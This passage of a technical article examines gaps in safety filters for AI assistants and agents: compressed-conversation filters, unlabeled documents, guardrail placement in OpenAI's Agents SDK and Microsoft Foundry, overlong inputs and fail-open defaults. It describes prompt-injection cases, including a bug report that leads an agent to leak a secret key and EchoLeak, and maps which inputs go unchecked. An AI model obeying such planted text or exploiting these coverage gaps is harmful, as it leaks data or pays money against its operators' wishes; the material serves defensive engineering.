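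Under the third scope, LiteLLM scans all the selected text on the first request and stores a hash, a short fingerprint, of each piece that passes. On later turns it sends the filter only new or edited text. In the twenty-turn example, the filter reads 3,900 tokens instead of 40,000. Imported conversations are also checked, since LiteLLM has no hashes for them. The ceiling-light question would still get through, because the filter reads it without the earlier turns. LiteLLM therefore tells operators to use the full scan for policies that need earlier context.

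### Checking a compressed conversation

Kim's *Defensive M2S* presents a way to keep some context with less computation. M2S stands for "multi-turn to single-turn". The method drops the model's replies and arranges the user's messages as a bulleted list, a numbered list or something resembling Python code. It trains a filter on these compressed conversations, and the filter receives new conversations in the same format.

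Kim applied this to Meta's LlamaGuard, NVIDIA's Nemotron and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, three filters with about 8 billion parameters each. The training set had 779 conversations, about half of them unsafe, with an average of 10.6 user messages per conversation. Kim then measured recall (the share of unsafe conversations a filter catches) on SafeDialBench, a set of 2,037 multi-turn attack examples. The table gives averages over three training runs.

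| Filter | Full conversation | Bulleted list | Numbered list | Code-like layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard | 75.1% | 24.1% | 24.5% | 17.2% |
| Nemotron | 99.0% | 67.6% | 87.8% | 82.9% |
| Qwen3Guard | 54.9% | 93.8% | 33.6% | 30.6% |

With bulleted lists, Qwen3Guard read an average of 173 tokens per conversation instead of 3,231, a cut of almost 95%. Training took 169,000 tokens instead of 15.7 million, or 93 times fewer. Nearly half of the 15.7 million were used to have a model write the assistant's side of the training conversations. A company that already has complete conversations could skip that step, so the reduction would be about fiftyfold.

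How much an operator saves depends on how long the model's replies are. In the earlier example, where questions and replies are equally long, a filter that rereads all the user's messages on every turn would read 21,000 tokens over twenty turns. That is about half of what it would read if it reread the full conversation each time, and it still grows with the square of the number of turns. The 95% cut comes from a benchmark in which replies make up most of the text.

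The accuracy results are much less reliable. Kim's main result is a rise in Qwen3Guard's recall from 54.9% to 93.8%, but the other eight compressed versions each did worse than the same filter reading full conversations. Changing Qwen3Guard's bullets to numbers, with the same words, lowered its recall to 33.6%. A filter that had learned to follow a conversation shouldn't depend so heavily on punctuation. Training a single filter on all three layouts didn't help either, as Qwen3Guard then caught only 31.4% of attacks in bulleted form.

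Recall alone can't show whether 93.8% is a good result, because a filter that flags every conversation scores 100%. Kim reports false alarms only for LlamaGuard, on a separate set with 93 harmless conversations. LlamaGuard wrongly flagged one or two of them, depending on the layout, and caught 98% of the attacks. But its recall fell to about 24% or less on the main benchmark, and Kim gives no false-alarm rate for the successful version of Qwen3Guard. Kim found no statistically significant difference between that version and Nemotron with full conversations, but three runs of each are too few to show that they are equally good.

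Dropping the replies also removes context that a filter may need. Suppose the customer had asked only what would suit a dark hallway, and the assistant had suggested a ceiling light. The compressed conversation would then mention a hallway and include a question about putting something up, but it wouldn't mention the light. Kim acknowledges that replies can carry safety-relevant information and that the experiments didn't include attackers who know about the compression. Kim also describes Crescendo, an attack that escalates by referring to the model's own replies. This attack fits poorly with the assumption that an attacker's intent is mostly in the user's messages.

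Nemotron scored 99.0% on full conversations, so operators who can afford to check the complete history have a reason to try that first, although this result is also reported without a false-alarm rate. Compression might suit a service with long replies and a tight budget, once the operator has tested it on a sample that includes many of the service's own harmless conversations.

### Who decides what counts as a document

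Retrieved documents add another difficulty because the right check for a filter to run may depend on where the text came from. Under Microsoft's classic guidance, the developer's code identifies a document by placing it between opening and closing "documents" tags, with triple quotation marks outside them. The safety system can check the text for indirect prompt injection, which Microsoft calls an indirect attack, only if the developer has marked the document this way and turned on the optional check.

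The developer must also escape the document by replacing characters such as line breaks and accented letters with codes used in JSON. Microsoft says this ensures that the safety system can parse the text. Developers can easily miss this step because the request is also in JSON, and the software that sends it normally does its own escaping. The doubled backslashes in Microsoft's example show that the document was escaped once by itself and again as part of the request.

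The guidance doesn't explain what happens if parsing fails, so a developer should test whether a badly escaped document causes an error or skips the check. In Microsoft's own example, the name "Josè" has a grave accent in the original email, but the escaped version has the code for an acute one. The mistake is harmless there, but it is a good reason to use a library function instead of escaping text by hand.

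If a document isn't labeled, which checks read it depends on where the application puts it. If the support assistant's code pastes the help pages into the customer's message, they become part of the latest user content, so the harm check should read them, as should the check for user attacks if it is on. If the code puts the pages in the system prompt, neither check reads them. With the tags, the indirect-attack check can apply in both places, and Microsoft gives an example of each.

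The check for user attacks is a poor substitute for the check for documents. Microsoft's newer page on Prompt Shields lists four kinds of user attack, such as trying to change the system's rules or give the model a new persona. Its list for documents has the same four and six more, including fraud, malware and commands to steal or delete data. Whether a sentence is an attack can also depend on its source. "Send the refund to this account" is an ordinary request from a customer, but it does not belong in a product review. Without a label showing the source, the filter cannot reliably tell the two cases apart.

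A platform can sometimes work out the label from how the text arrived, for example when a filter runs on search results. Microsoft's newer page has a sample request with a separate field for data sources and a switch for checking documents. This suggests that the platform may recognise documents it has fetched itself, but Microsoft doesn't explain how it identifies them or whether the old tags still work. The platform can't use this method to tell where text came from when a customer pastes it into the chat. If someone pastes in a courier's email and asks what it means, the email arrives as part of the customer's message.

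Labels also control Spotlighting, a Microsoft feature that is off by default. It converts documents into base-64, an encoding made up mostly of letters and digits, so that the model treats them as less trustworthy than the user's words. The encoding adds tokens and can push a large document over the input limit. Text that the system hasn't recognised as a document presumably gets neither the encoding nor the check.

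To reduce false alarms, Microsoft suggests exempting trusted sources from document scanning. The retailer's own help site shouldn't qualify if it includes public reviews, because the exemption would let any reviewer's text through unscanned.

A filter that receives a document can still misjudge it. EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw in the workplace assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. A single email could make the assistant leak company data without any action by the user. Microsoft finished patching the flaw in May 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Reddy and Gujral report in *EchoLeak* that the attack evaded Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions, which suggests that the classifier received the email but failed to detect the attack.

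## Checks that run at only some steps of an agent

An agent works through a task in a loop. The model generates a tool call, the surrounding software runs the tool and adds the result to the context, and the model reads the whole context again before its next step. The loop ends when the model responds without calling a tool. A filter that runs only at the start misses anything added to the context later, even if it can read every channel.

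*Securing AI agents* (Matsuzaki, 2026), a post for the monitoring company Datadog, demonstrates this with a planted instruction. A user asks an agent to read and summarise a bug report on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The report contains a line telling the agent to call a second tool, which returns a secret key, and to include the key in its reply. Datadog's filter checked six pieces of text, with blocking turned off so the attack could run to the end.

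| Text checked | Verdict | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | Safe | 1.83 s |
| The call to fetch the bug report | Safe | 1.88 s |
| The bug report | Unsafe | 1.46 s |
| The call to fetch the secret | Unsafe | 2.16 s |
| The secret | Unsafe | 1.56 s |
| The final answer | Unsafe | 1.55 s |

The filter correctly passed the user's request, which had nothing wrong with it. The planted line would have arrived at the third step whatever product was in use. Datadog sells this filter, and one scripted attack is little evidence of how many others it would catch.

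The six checks took 10.4 seconds in total, which helps explain why developers leave some out. Matsuzaki suggests starting with tool results and the final answer. With blocking on, the check on tool results would have stopped the planted line before the model read it. Even the full set of checks misses the tool definitions, because the sample code sends them to the model on every pass but gives the filter only the messages and the system prompt.

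Developers can't always choose where to put a check. In Amazon's managed agents, AWS runs the agent loop, and the developer's code runs only inside the tools. That code receives the current call but not the conversation that led to it. A check there can block a suspicious result, but it can't determine whether the user's request gave the model any reason to make the call.

### Guardrails in OpenAI's Agents SDK

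OpenAI's Agents SDK is a kit for building agents in Python or JavaScript. It has three kinds of guardrail, and according to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, each runs at different places:

- Input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain.
- Output guardrails run only for the agent that produces the final answer.
- Tool guardrails run only on the function tools to which the developer has attached them.

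A chain forms when one agent passes the conversation to another, which OpenAI calls a handoff. A shop might have a triage agent that takes every question and a refund agent that takes over when someone wants money back. The handoff appears to the model as a tool, with a name such as transfer_to_refund_agent. OpenAI's *Handoffs* explains that, by default, the new agent receives the entire conversation history, including whatever the first agent's tools returned. The new agent's input guardrail doesn't run on any of this history.

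OpenAI limits input guardrails to the first agent because they are meant for user input, and the user's message goes to that agent. This makes sense for the customer's own words, which often don't need checking again at each handoff. But by the time of the handoff, the history may also contain order records, web pages and emails. Developers can filter tool calls and results out of the history at the handoff, but a refund agent may need the order record.

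Tool guardrails can cover this material, because they can check a tool's arguments before it runs and its result afterwards. But they work only on functions that the developer has written and registered as tools. *Guardrails*, the guide to the Python version, lists what they skip. They skip handoffs because the SDK runs these through a separate path, even though handoffs look like tools to the model. They also skip hosted tools, such as web search, file search, the code interpreter and connections to remote MCP servers. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way of connecting models to outside tools.) The built-in tools for operating a computer, running shell commands and editing files are skipped too. A developer can let one agent use another as a tool, but the function that sets this up doesn't currently accept tool guardrails directly.

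These exclusions matter because web search and remote servers are among the tools most likely to return text written by strangers, and a shell command can do more damage than most functions a developer would write. The hosted tools are probably excluded because OpenAI runs them on its own servers, so the developer's software can't intervene before the model receives the result. That doesn't explain why the shell and file-editing tools, which run locally, are also excluded.

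According to OpenAI's *ガードレール*, the Japanese edition of its JavaScript guide, an output guardrail's function can receive the items generated during the turn as well as the output it checks. A developer could use these items to look for signs that something went wrong earlier in the turn, but the tools have already run by then.

### Checks that finish after the model has started

An input guardrail can also act too late, because the Agents SDK starts it at the same time as the agent by default. OpenAI's *Guardrails*, the guide to the JavaScript version, warns that the model may already have used tokens or run tools by the time the guardrail flags the input. The alternative is blocking execution, in which the agent doesn't start until the check has finished.

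Suppose a check takes 1.8 seconds, about as long as the first one in Datadog's demonstration, and the agent takes five seconds to finish its work. The customer waits 6.8 seconds with blocking and five without it. But without blocking, the model could call the refund tool after one second, and the tool could pay immediately. The guardrail would then trip 0.8 seconds later, and the SDK would stop the run after the refund had already been paid.

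The filter received the message and judged it correctly, so this is neither a coverage gap nor a detection failure. The earlier formula would count the message as caught. An operator who looked only at the guardrail's log would see a successful detection and might never connect it with the refund.

OpenAI recommends blocking checks when starting the agent would cost too much or be too risky, and parallel checks when speed matters more. If an assistant only searches help pages, a parallel check that finishes late wastes little more than some tokens. An assistant that issues refunds could keep the parallel check on the customer's message and add a second check to the refund tool, since a tool's input guardrail always runs before the tool does.

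Developers who copy OpenAI's samples will get different guardrail timing depending on their programming language, because the JavaScript sample turns blocking on and the Python sample leaves the parallel default in place. The JavaScript guide also reverses the test in its sample, which is meant to stop customers from asking a support agent to do their maths homework. The input guardrail triggers only when the question is *not* homework. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* has the correct test.

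### Four points in Microsoft Foundry

Microsoft's Foundry platform attaches checks to steps in the loop rather than to an agent's position in a chain. An operator builds a guardrail from controls. Each control specifies a risk, such as violence, and the intervention points where Foundry should look for it. The table combines Microsoft's descriptions of these points with its list of where they apply.

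| Intervention point | What the filter reads | Models | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| User input | The query sent to the model or agent | Yes | Yes |
| Tool call | The chosen tool and the arguments for it | No | Yes, in preview |
| Tool response | Everything the tool returns, before the agent stores it | No | Yes, in preview |
| Output | The final answer | Yes | Yes |

If a blocking control finds a problem in a tool call, Foundry doesn't run the tool, and the agent stops until the user writes again. A control that checks tool responses can stop a planted instruction before it enters the agent's memory. Amazon's guardrail skips this check when a developer attaches it through the Converse API.

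Even when a guardrail includes these points, they work only for tools that support them. Microsoft lists eight such tools, including its Bing search tools, its browser tool and tools connected through OpenAPI, a standard way of describing web services. The controls have no effect on other tools, including MCP servers, which Foundry agents can use. An operator could therefore turn on every control at every point and still leave some tool results unchecked.

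Some controls also work for models but not for agents. According to Microsoft's overview, these include Spotlighting, which encodes documents so that the model trusts them less, and the check that answers agree with their sources. They have no effect on an agent even if its guardrail contains them. However, Microsoft says in its instructions for guided setup that Foundry turns on Spotlighting for agents that call external tools. One of the two documents must be out of date, and until a team has tested its agent, it is safer to assume that the agent doesn't have Spotlighting.

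Microsoft lets operators set a model's guardrail to record problems without blocking anything, but it doesn't offer that option for agents. This makes it harder to try out a check on tool results, because every false alarm during the trial will stop a task.

Microsoft estimates that each intervention point in Foundry adds about 50 to 100 milliseconds. At that rate, six checks like those in Datadog's demonstration would take 0.3 to 0.6 seconds instead of more than ten. The two products may do quite different amounts of work, but a Foundry operator has less reason to leave the tool points off to save time.

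### When the agent's guardrail replaces the model's

In Foundry, a model and the agent that uses it can each have a guardrail. The agent's guardrail fully overrides the model's, so a strict setting on the model may not protect an agent built on it.

In an example from Microsoft, a model has violence detection set to High for user input and output. An agent that uses this model has it set to Low at the same two points and has no violence controls for tools. Foundry scans the user's questions and the agent's final answers at Low. It doesn't scan what the agent sends to tools, or the results that come back, for violence.

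Microsoft's explanation of the levels makes it hard to tell whether the agent in this example has a stricter or looser filter than the model. Microsoft calls Low the least restrictive setting and High the most restrictive, but according to its table, Low flags content of low severity and above, which should catch the most, while High flags only the most severe content. If the descriptions of what gets flagged are correct, the agent's filter is stricter than the model's, but nothing scans the tool steps in either case.

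Those steps go unscanned here because the agent's own guardrail has no tool controls. The override isn't the cause, since a model's guardrail doesn't run at the tool points. But the override can remove tool checks that an agent used to have. An agent without its own guardrail inherits its model's, which may include tool controls that do nothing for the model but should work for the agent. If a colleague later gives the agent its own guardrail to adjust the violence setting and adds no tool controls, the old tool checks stop.

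Hosted agents, which developers supply to Foundry as packaged programs, can also run without a content safety guardrail. Microsoft's *Add a content safety guardrail to a hosted agent* explains that this happens when the agent's definition omits a setting called rai_config. If the setting is there but names no policy, Foundry applies the Microsoft default. This differs from the inheritance described in the overview, so a team that knows the overview's rule might expect protection that its hosted agent doesn't have. Microsoft also describes the guardrail for hosted agents as screening prompts and responses, and doesn't mention tool calls.

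Microsoft applies guardrails only to agents developed in its Foundry Agent Service. Companies can use the Foundry Control Plane to register agents built elsewhere and manage all their agents together, but the guardrails don't apply to these external agents. Brady (2026) reports in *What's new in Microsoft Foundry* that registration of external agents became generally available in November, so more companies may now have agents with and without these guardrails in the same list.

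This restriction may be loosening. Microsoft's *Your Agents Are Running. But Are They Safe and Compliant?* (2026), also from November, describes a policy engine that sits underneath the guardrails and works across frameworks and clouds. It also introduces a dashboard for confirming that controls are in place across a company's agents. The dashboard would help find an agent with no guardrail, but an assigned control can still have no effect on a tool that doesn't support it. In the meantime, Microsoft's *Use Foundry Content Safety middleware with LangChain* shows how a team that builds agents with LangChain can call Microsoft's checks from its own code.

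### A refund handled by two agents

Suppose the retailer splits its support assistant into a triage agent and a refund agent. A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. The triage agent looks up the order with one of the retailer's own functions and gets tracking notes from the courier's MCP server. It then hands the conversation to the refund agent, with a one-line reason for the handoff.

In the Agents SDK version, each agent has an input guardrail and an output guardrail. The order lookup has tool guardrails, and the retailer uses OpenAI's hosted connection to reach the courier. In the Foundry version, both agents have guardrails with controls at all four points, and the order lookup is an OpenAPI tool, which supports these controls. The refund agent receives the full history in both versions. The table shows which of the texts its model reads have been through a filter.

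| Text the refund agent's model reads | Agents SDK | Foundry |
|---|---|---|
| The refund agent's system prompt | Unchecked | Unchecked |
| The refund agent's tool definitions | Unchecked | Unchecked |
| The customer's message | Checked for the triage agent | Checked for the triage agent |
| Arguments for the order lookup | Checked | Checked |
| The order record | Checked | Checked |
| Arguments for the courier's server | Unchecked | Unchecked |
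| The courier's tracking notes | Unchecked | Unchecked |
| The handoff and its reason | Unchecked | Unclear |

The tracking notes are the most worrying entry, because someone outside the company wrote them and neither version checks them. An instruction in the notes to refund the order twice would reach the one agent that can pay money out. This gap exists because the courier's server is a kind of tool that the checks don't cover in either version, not because the retailer forgot to turn something on.

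Of the four agent-level guardrails in the Agents SDK version, only the triage agent's input guardrail and the refund agent's output guardrail run. If the retailer had relied on those alone, the customer's message would have been the only text in the table to be checked. Even that check may have applied the wrong rules. The triage agent's input guardrail might look for abuse and off-topic questions, while the refund agent's input guardrail, which never runs on this message, might look for attempts to claim someone else's refund.

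The refund agent's input guardrail could run later, if the customer replies and the application starts the next run with that agent. The agent would then be first in the chain, and its guardrail should receive whatever history the application passes in. The guardrail would check the tracking notes for the first time at that point, possibly after the agent had paid the refund.

The entry for Foundry is unclear because Microsoft defines user input in two ways. Its overview describes user input as the prompt sent to a model or agent, which could include a message from another agent. Its fuller description of the intervention points describes it as a query sent from a user, which seems to exclude such messages. Under the broader definition, the refund agent's guardrail would check the reason for the handoff, and it might also check the tracking notes if the application pasted the history into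 the same message.

Both versions check text as it arrives at certain steps, but neither checks the complete prompt just before the second model reads it. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification, an open standard published in June 2026, defines eight points where checks can run, including one that inspects the full context before every model call. A filter there could in principle read every row of the table, but it can check only what the application passes to it. Developers also have to choose which points to use. In Microsoft's example of an agent that must not email outsiders, the only check runs before a tool call.

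### Putting the check beside the tool

OpenAI and Microsoft both attach guardrails to individual agents on the grounds that different agents need different rules. A strict violence filter would repeatedly flag an agent that sorts injury complaints, but it might suit one that recommends toys. Microsoft notes that even agents built on the same model can need different guardrails, and its guided setup applies stricter filtering to agents that serve the public than to those for internal teams. But an internal assistant that reads email from outside can receive the same planted instructions as a public one, even if its users are trusted. Where an agent gets its text, which is a separate question in the setup, therefore matters at least as much as who uses it.

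This argument supports Foundry's override, since an agent with special needs must be able to depart from its model's settings. It fits less well with OpenAI's rule about the first agent. A developer can write an input guardrail for the refund agent, but the SDK doesn't run it on conversations that reach that agent by handoff.

OpenAI therefore advises developers who need a check around every custom tool call to put it next to the tool that creates the side effect. A few lines of ordinary code on the refund tool could refuse any refund that exceeds the order total or is for another customer's order. This would stop a double refund whether the instruction came from the customer, the tracking notes or a mistake by the model, and it would work for every agent that used the tool.

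The check wouldn't close the coverage gap, because the model would still read the courier's notes unfiltered. An instruction planted in them could make the model tell the customer something false or ask for their card number. Neither action involves the refund tool, so the output guardrail would be the only remaining protection.

Recommendations differ on how much a check beside the tool should read. Matsuzaki favours giving it the full conversation, so that it can judge whether the call fits the user's request. In the Datadog demonstration, fetching a secret was suspicious largely because the user had asked for a summary. For agents that do cybersecurity work, OpenAI recommends giving a separate reviewer the exact proposed action and only the context needed to evaluate it. A reviewer that reads less is also exposed to less planted text. For the refund tool, checking the amount against a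 limit requires only the order record, but checking whether the customer wanted a refund or a new kettle requires reading the conversation.

A developer can mark a tool as needing approval, and the run then pauses until a member of staff or a policy accepts or rejects the call. OpenAI says this also works after a handoff and inside an agent that another agent is using as a tool. It also recommends approvals for shell commands and sensitive MCP actions, which tool guardrails don't cover. The retailer could require approval for refunds above a certain amount and let the agent pay smaller ones itself. It would need to change OpenAI's sample code, which approves every pending call automatically.

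## Inputs too long for the filter, and checks that do not finish

A check at the right step can still end without a verdict. The text may be too long for the filter to check in one pass, or the filter may be out of service, too slow, or unable to open an attached file. The surrounding software must then either pass the text to the model anyway or withhold it.

### Why filters have shorter windows than models

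Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) write in *Prompt Overflow* that most filters are small and have short inspection windows to limit delay and cost. They compare Llama Prompt Guard 2, which accepts 512 tokens, with OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which is no longer a recent model and accepts 400,000, about 781 times as many.

Long inputs are slow to check partly because most classifiers, like chat models, are transformers, a type of neural network. In each layer, a standard transformer classifier compares every token with every other, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the input's length. Reading 100,000 tokens in one pass takes 10 billion comparisons per layer, while reading them in 196 pieces of 512 takes about 51 million. Other parts of the computation grow only in proportion to length, so splitting the input reduces the total computation by less than these figures suggest, but the reduction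 still matters for a filter that has to finish before the model can start.

Vendors are quickly raising the limits on how much text their filters accept. According to Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes*, every filter in Model Armor accepted up to 2,000 tokens in May 2025. Google raised the limit for its prompt injection filter to 10,000 that July and to 65,536 in August 2026. Arthur raised the limit for its toxicity classifier from 1,200 to 8,000 tokens. In the note *July 16, 2025*, Tatsumi (2025) asks customers who run Arthur's software on their own machines to change the limit themselves, so anyone who installed the update without reading the note may still have the old one.

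Google Cloud now gives these limits for Model Armor:

| What Model Armor looks for | Limit |
|---|---|
| Prompt injection and attempts to bypass the model's rules | 65,536 tokens |
| Hate speech, harassment, sexual and dangerous content | 65,536 tokens |
| Child sexual abuse material | 65,536 tokens |
| Sensitive data, such as card numbers | 0.5 MB, or about 130,000 tokens of English |
| Malicious links | The first 256 links |
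| Anything in a file or image | 4 MB per file or image |

A 100,000-token contract is short enough for the sensitive-data filter to check for card numbers, but too long for the filter that looks for planted instructions. A file can also meet the size limit and far exceed the token limit, because 4 MB of plain English text is about a million tokens. The sensitive-data limit is measured in bytes, and a Chinese character usually takes three bytes while an English letter takes one, so that filter can check only about a third as many characters in Chinese as in English.

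Google sets no token limit for real-time streaming, in which the application sends the text in a series of chunks. But Google doesn't specify in its list of limits how much of the earlier text the filter considers with each new chunk, so the filter may not judge the whole text together.

### Truncation, chunks and overlapping windows

The simplest way to handle a long input is to truncate it, keeping only the first part. A filter with a 512-token window then reads 0.5% of a 100,000-token input. The support assistant's prompt has 17,240 tokens, of which the system prompt is the first 1,200 if the application puts it at the front. Given this whole prompt, that filter would read less than half of the retailer's own instructions and nothing that an outsider wrote.

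Meta recommends splitting long prompts into segments and scanning them in parallel. The number of windows is

k = ⌈(N − W) / S⌉ + 1

where N is the length of the input, W is the length of the window and S is the step from the start of one window to the start of the next. The first window covers W tokens, each further window moves S tokens along, and the brackets mean rounding up, because a leftover piece needs a window too. If S equals W, the windows are separate chunks. If S is half of W, each window shares half its text with the next.

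Each window adds another chance of a false alarm. If the filter wrongly flags a harmless window with probability f, and errors are independent across windows, it flags a harmless input of k windows with probability 1 − (1 − f)^k. The table uses an input of 100,000 tokens, a 512-token window and f = 0.1%.

| Method | Step | Windows | Share of input read | Chance of flagging a harmless input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
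| Truncation | None | 1 | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Separate chunks | 512 | 196 | 100% | 18% |
| Half overlap | 256 | 390 | 100% | 32% |

Scanning the support assistant's prompt takes 34 non-overlapping windows, with a false-alarm rate of 3.3%. Overlapping the windows by half increases the count to 67 and the false-alarm rate to 6.5%. Scanning the windows in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the computation or the false alarms.

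A false-alarm rate of 0.1% per window is stricter than the 1% behind Meta's published catch rates. At 1%, the filter would flag 86% of harmless inputs that span 196 windows. To bring the rate for the whole input back to 1%, the operator would need a threshold that gives only about one false alarm in 20,000 windows. That threshold would catch fewer attacks, so Meta's published catch rates wouldn't apply to it.

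In real documents, errors in different windows will not be independent. Overlapping windows share text and tend to share errors, so the 32% figure, which assumes independence, is probably too high. Errors also cluster by document, so a staff handbook full of commands might trigger the filter in dozens of windows while a novel of the same length triggers it in none.

Overlapping windows take twice as much compute as separate chunks, but they protect sentences that fall across a boundary. If a 50-token instruction can start anywhere in a long text, separate 512-token chunks will split it about one time in ten, and both halves may look harmless. With overlap, at least one window contains all of any passage up to W − S + 1 tokens long, which here is 257 tokens, or roughly a thousand characters.

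### Meaning spread across windows

The software has to turn 196 scores into one decision, usually by taking the highest. An average would hide a single bad window. If one window scores 0.99 and the other 195 score 0.01, the average is 0.015.

The highest score still reflects only one window. In a long transcript, the ceiling lights from the earlier example and the question "How do I put one up myself?" can fall into different windows. Both windows then get low scores, so the higher of the two is also low. Combining the scores another way would not help, because the classifier never judged the two passages together.

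Zhou and colleagues found that several leading filters reliably caught attacks in short inputs but missed the same attacks in overlong inputs, even though chat models still understood them.

Such a scan leaves a coverage gap in the sense used here, because the model read one text and the filter read 196 separate ones. A log of scanned tokens won't reveal the gap, since the filter received every token. A longer window can close it. Model Armor's limit of 65,536 tokens, for example, is nearly four times the length of the support assistant's prompt. Even with a long enough window, an operator needs to test the classifier on long inputs to find out whether it will notice one hostile sentence among thousands of harmless ones.

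### Skipped results in Model Armor

When a Model Armor filter finds a match, it reports MATCH_FOUND, even if the text is over the token limit. If it finds nothing, it reports NO_MATCH_FOUND for text within the limit and EXECUTION_SKIPPED for longer text, with a message giving the limit as the reason. The filter therefore seems to scan part of an overlong text, which can reveal an attack but can't rule one out. Google Cloud doesn't specify which part it scans.

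The calling application has to notice when a check did not finish. Google Cloud's *SanitizationResult* describes a reply whose overall match state uses only two values, match and no match. A separate field, invocationResult, is SUCCESS if all the filters ran, PARTIAL if some didn't, and FAILURE if none did. Each filter also has its own match state, execution state and messages.

Suppose the retailer's application sends Model Armor a supplier's contract of 100,000 tokens. The contract exceeds the injection filter's limit but not the sensitive-data filter's, and neither filter finds anything. The overall state is then presumably "no match", which the reference explains as "input passed all filters". An application that reads only this field would treat the contract as clean. The value PARTIAL in the other field would show that part of the check was missing.

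A careful application blocks text on any match, and lets text through only if there is no match and invocationResult is SUCCESS. In all other cases it should read the messages, because the right response depends on the cause:

- If the text is too long, the application has to split it and send it again.
- A server error may clear up on a second attempt.
- A missing permission needs an administrator.

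The reference lists only server errors and permissions as reasons the filter may be skipped. A developer who relied on it alone might keep resending a document that is too long for the filter.

A filter can also report a skipped result after finding a match. In September 2026, Google previewed exclusion rules, which are lists of words and patterns that operators use to suppress false alarms. Model Armor applies these rules only to the first 130,000 tokens. If a filter finds a match in a longer text and no exclusion rule applies to it in that first portion, the filter reports EXECUTION_SKIPPED. Google says this result helps ensure safety, which is true if the application blocks skipped text. An application that lets skipped text through passes on text in which the filter has already found a match.

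Operators can turn this caution off by accident. Google Cloud's *TemplateMetadata* lists an option under which "partial detector failures should be ignored", and the sample command in Google Cloud's *Get started with Apigee Model Armor policies* turns it on. (Apigee is Google's API management gateway.) A team that copies the command to try the product could leave the option on in production.

Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* makes the calling service responsible for blocking, so even a clear verdict stops nothing if that service doesn't handle it correctly. Before version 3.14, for example, Kong's gateway plugin silently ignored results from filter types it didn't recognise. It now blocks those requests.

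### Attachments that a filter cannot scan

Sometimes a request contains only a file ID or web address instead of the attachment itself, and the model provider fetches the file later. A gateway between the application and the provider then has no file to give the filter.

The LiteLLM gateway can pass requests to Model Armor, and since version 1.92.0 it has sent attached documents as well as message text. LiteLLM's *Google Cloud Model Armor* describes four cases in which the scan can't finish. The fail_on_error setting, on by default, determines what happens then.

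| Problem | Default | With fail_on_error off |
|---|---|---|
| The request has only a file ID or web address | LiteLLM blocks the request | The attachment goes through unscanned |
| The document is over 4 MB | LiteLLM blocks the request | The attachment goes through unscanned |
| LiteLLM can't decode the attached data | LiteLLM blocks the request | The attachment goes through unscanned |
| Model Armor returns an error | LiteLLM blocks the request | LiteLLM skips that attachment and scans the others |

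The block in the first row will affect ordinary users because, according to LiteLLM, Google's own model platform recommends sending files by reference. An administrator might respond by turning off fail_on_error, but that would also let through oversized files and anything that arrives while Model Armor is down. LiteLLM offers a narrower setting, skip_unscannable_attachments, which exempts only files sent by reference. The model still reads those files unchecked, but the other three protections remain.

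Images are an exception to the cautious default, because LiteLLM doesn't scan them through this connection and lets them pass even with fail_on_error on. In tool results from MCP servers, it scans only the text and passes on images, audio and embedded resources unchanged. If that text is too long for Model Armor, LiteLLM treats it as an error, so by default the model doesn't receive the result. LiteLLM's documentation doesn't describe a similar rule for chat messages that are too long, so an operator should test what happens to them.

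Model Armor can screen images if an application calls it directly, but it accepts only one image per request, without accompanying text, and ignores images inside documents. If a customer sends the retailer a photo of a broken kettle and asks "Can I get a refund for this?", the application must submit the photo and the question separately for Model Armor to check both. Image screening also works only in Google's US and EU multi-regions. Elsewhere, the reply to a prompt containing an image has FAILURE in the invocationResult field, which a hasty developer may not check.

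LiteLLM has a logging-only mode for trying out a filter without blocking, but it doesn't scan attached documents. A company could run this mode for a month, see few alarms, and then find on the first day of blocking that many attachments fail the check.

### Defaults when a check fails

When a check can't finish, a system that fails open lets the content through, and one that fails closed blocks it. Vendors have chosen different defaults.

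OpenAI's Guardrails library wraps the code that an application uses to call a model. By default, if a guardrail fails to run, the library reports that the guardrail wasn't triggered, as it would for harmless text, and the application continues. Developers who want an error instead have to set `raise_guardrail_errors` to true. OpenAI's *Quickstart*, in a copy from November 2025, calls the default "Fail-Safe Mode". The name may mislead engineers, who often use "fail-safe" for a machine that stops when something breaks.

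OpenAI's example of a failure is an invalid model name in the configuration. Unlike a brief outage, this mistake lasts until somebody corrects it, so the guardrail would fail on every request and report each time that it was not triggered, much like the LiteLLM filters that never ran.

Grafana, a company known for monitoring software, offers "guards" that check a request before each model call. They are off by default, and operators have to enable them in the application's settings. Grafana's *Set up guards* gives a time limit of five seconds, after which the check presumably counts as failed, and by default the application then calls the model anyway. Some guards use a language model as the judge, which takes longer on longer texts, so checks on the longest inputs are the most likely to time out and let the input through unchecked. Operators can choose to fail closed instead, which blocks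 the call when a check fails.

Redpanda's *How Guardrails Work*, by contrast, describes a gateway that rejects the request or withholds the response if it can't complete a check. When the model streams its answer, the gateway holds each batch of text until its check finishes. It can't recall batches it has already delivered, so a failure partway through leaves the customer with an incomplete answer.

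AISIX, a gateway made by API7, also fails closed by default. API7's *Azure AI Content Safety Guardrails* explains that AISIX never truncates text for Microsoft's filter. It splits long text into pieces of at most 10,000 characters and checks each piece in its own call. The time limit, three seconds in API7's example, applies to each call, not to the whole check. A 100,000-token document needs about 40 calls. If they ran one after another and each took just under three seconds, the check would take nearly two minutes without timing out.

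TrueFoundry, another gateway, is less cautious when it connects to Model Armor. It lists "enforce_but_ignore_on_error" as the default, so the gateway blocks what the filter flags but lets requests through when the filter itself fails. For Microsoft's Prompt Shield, TrueFoundry warns that requests over 10,000 characters (about 2,500 tokens) fail unless the operator turns on chunking. If the same default applies there, all those requests would go to the model unchecked.

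| System | Default if the check fails | Setting that reverses it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Guardrails | Open | raise_guardrail_errors |
| Grafana guards | Open | hooks.failOpen |
| TrueFoundry with Model Armor | Open | Enforcing strategy |
| Redpanda | Closed | None described |
| LiteLLM with Model Armor | Closed | fail_on_error |
| API7's AISIX with Azure | Closed | fail_open |

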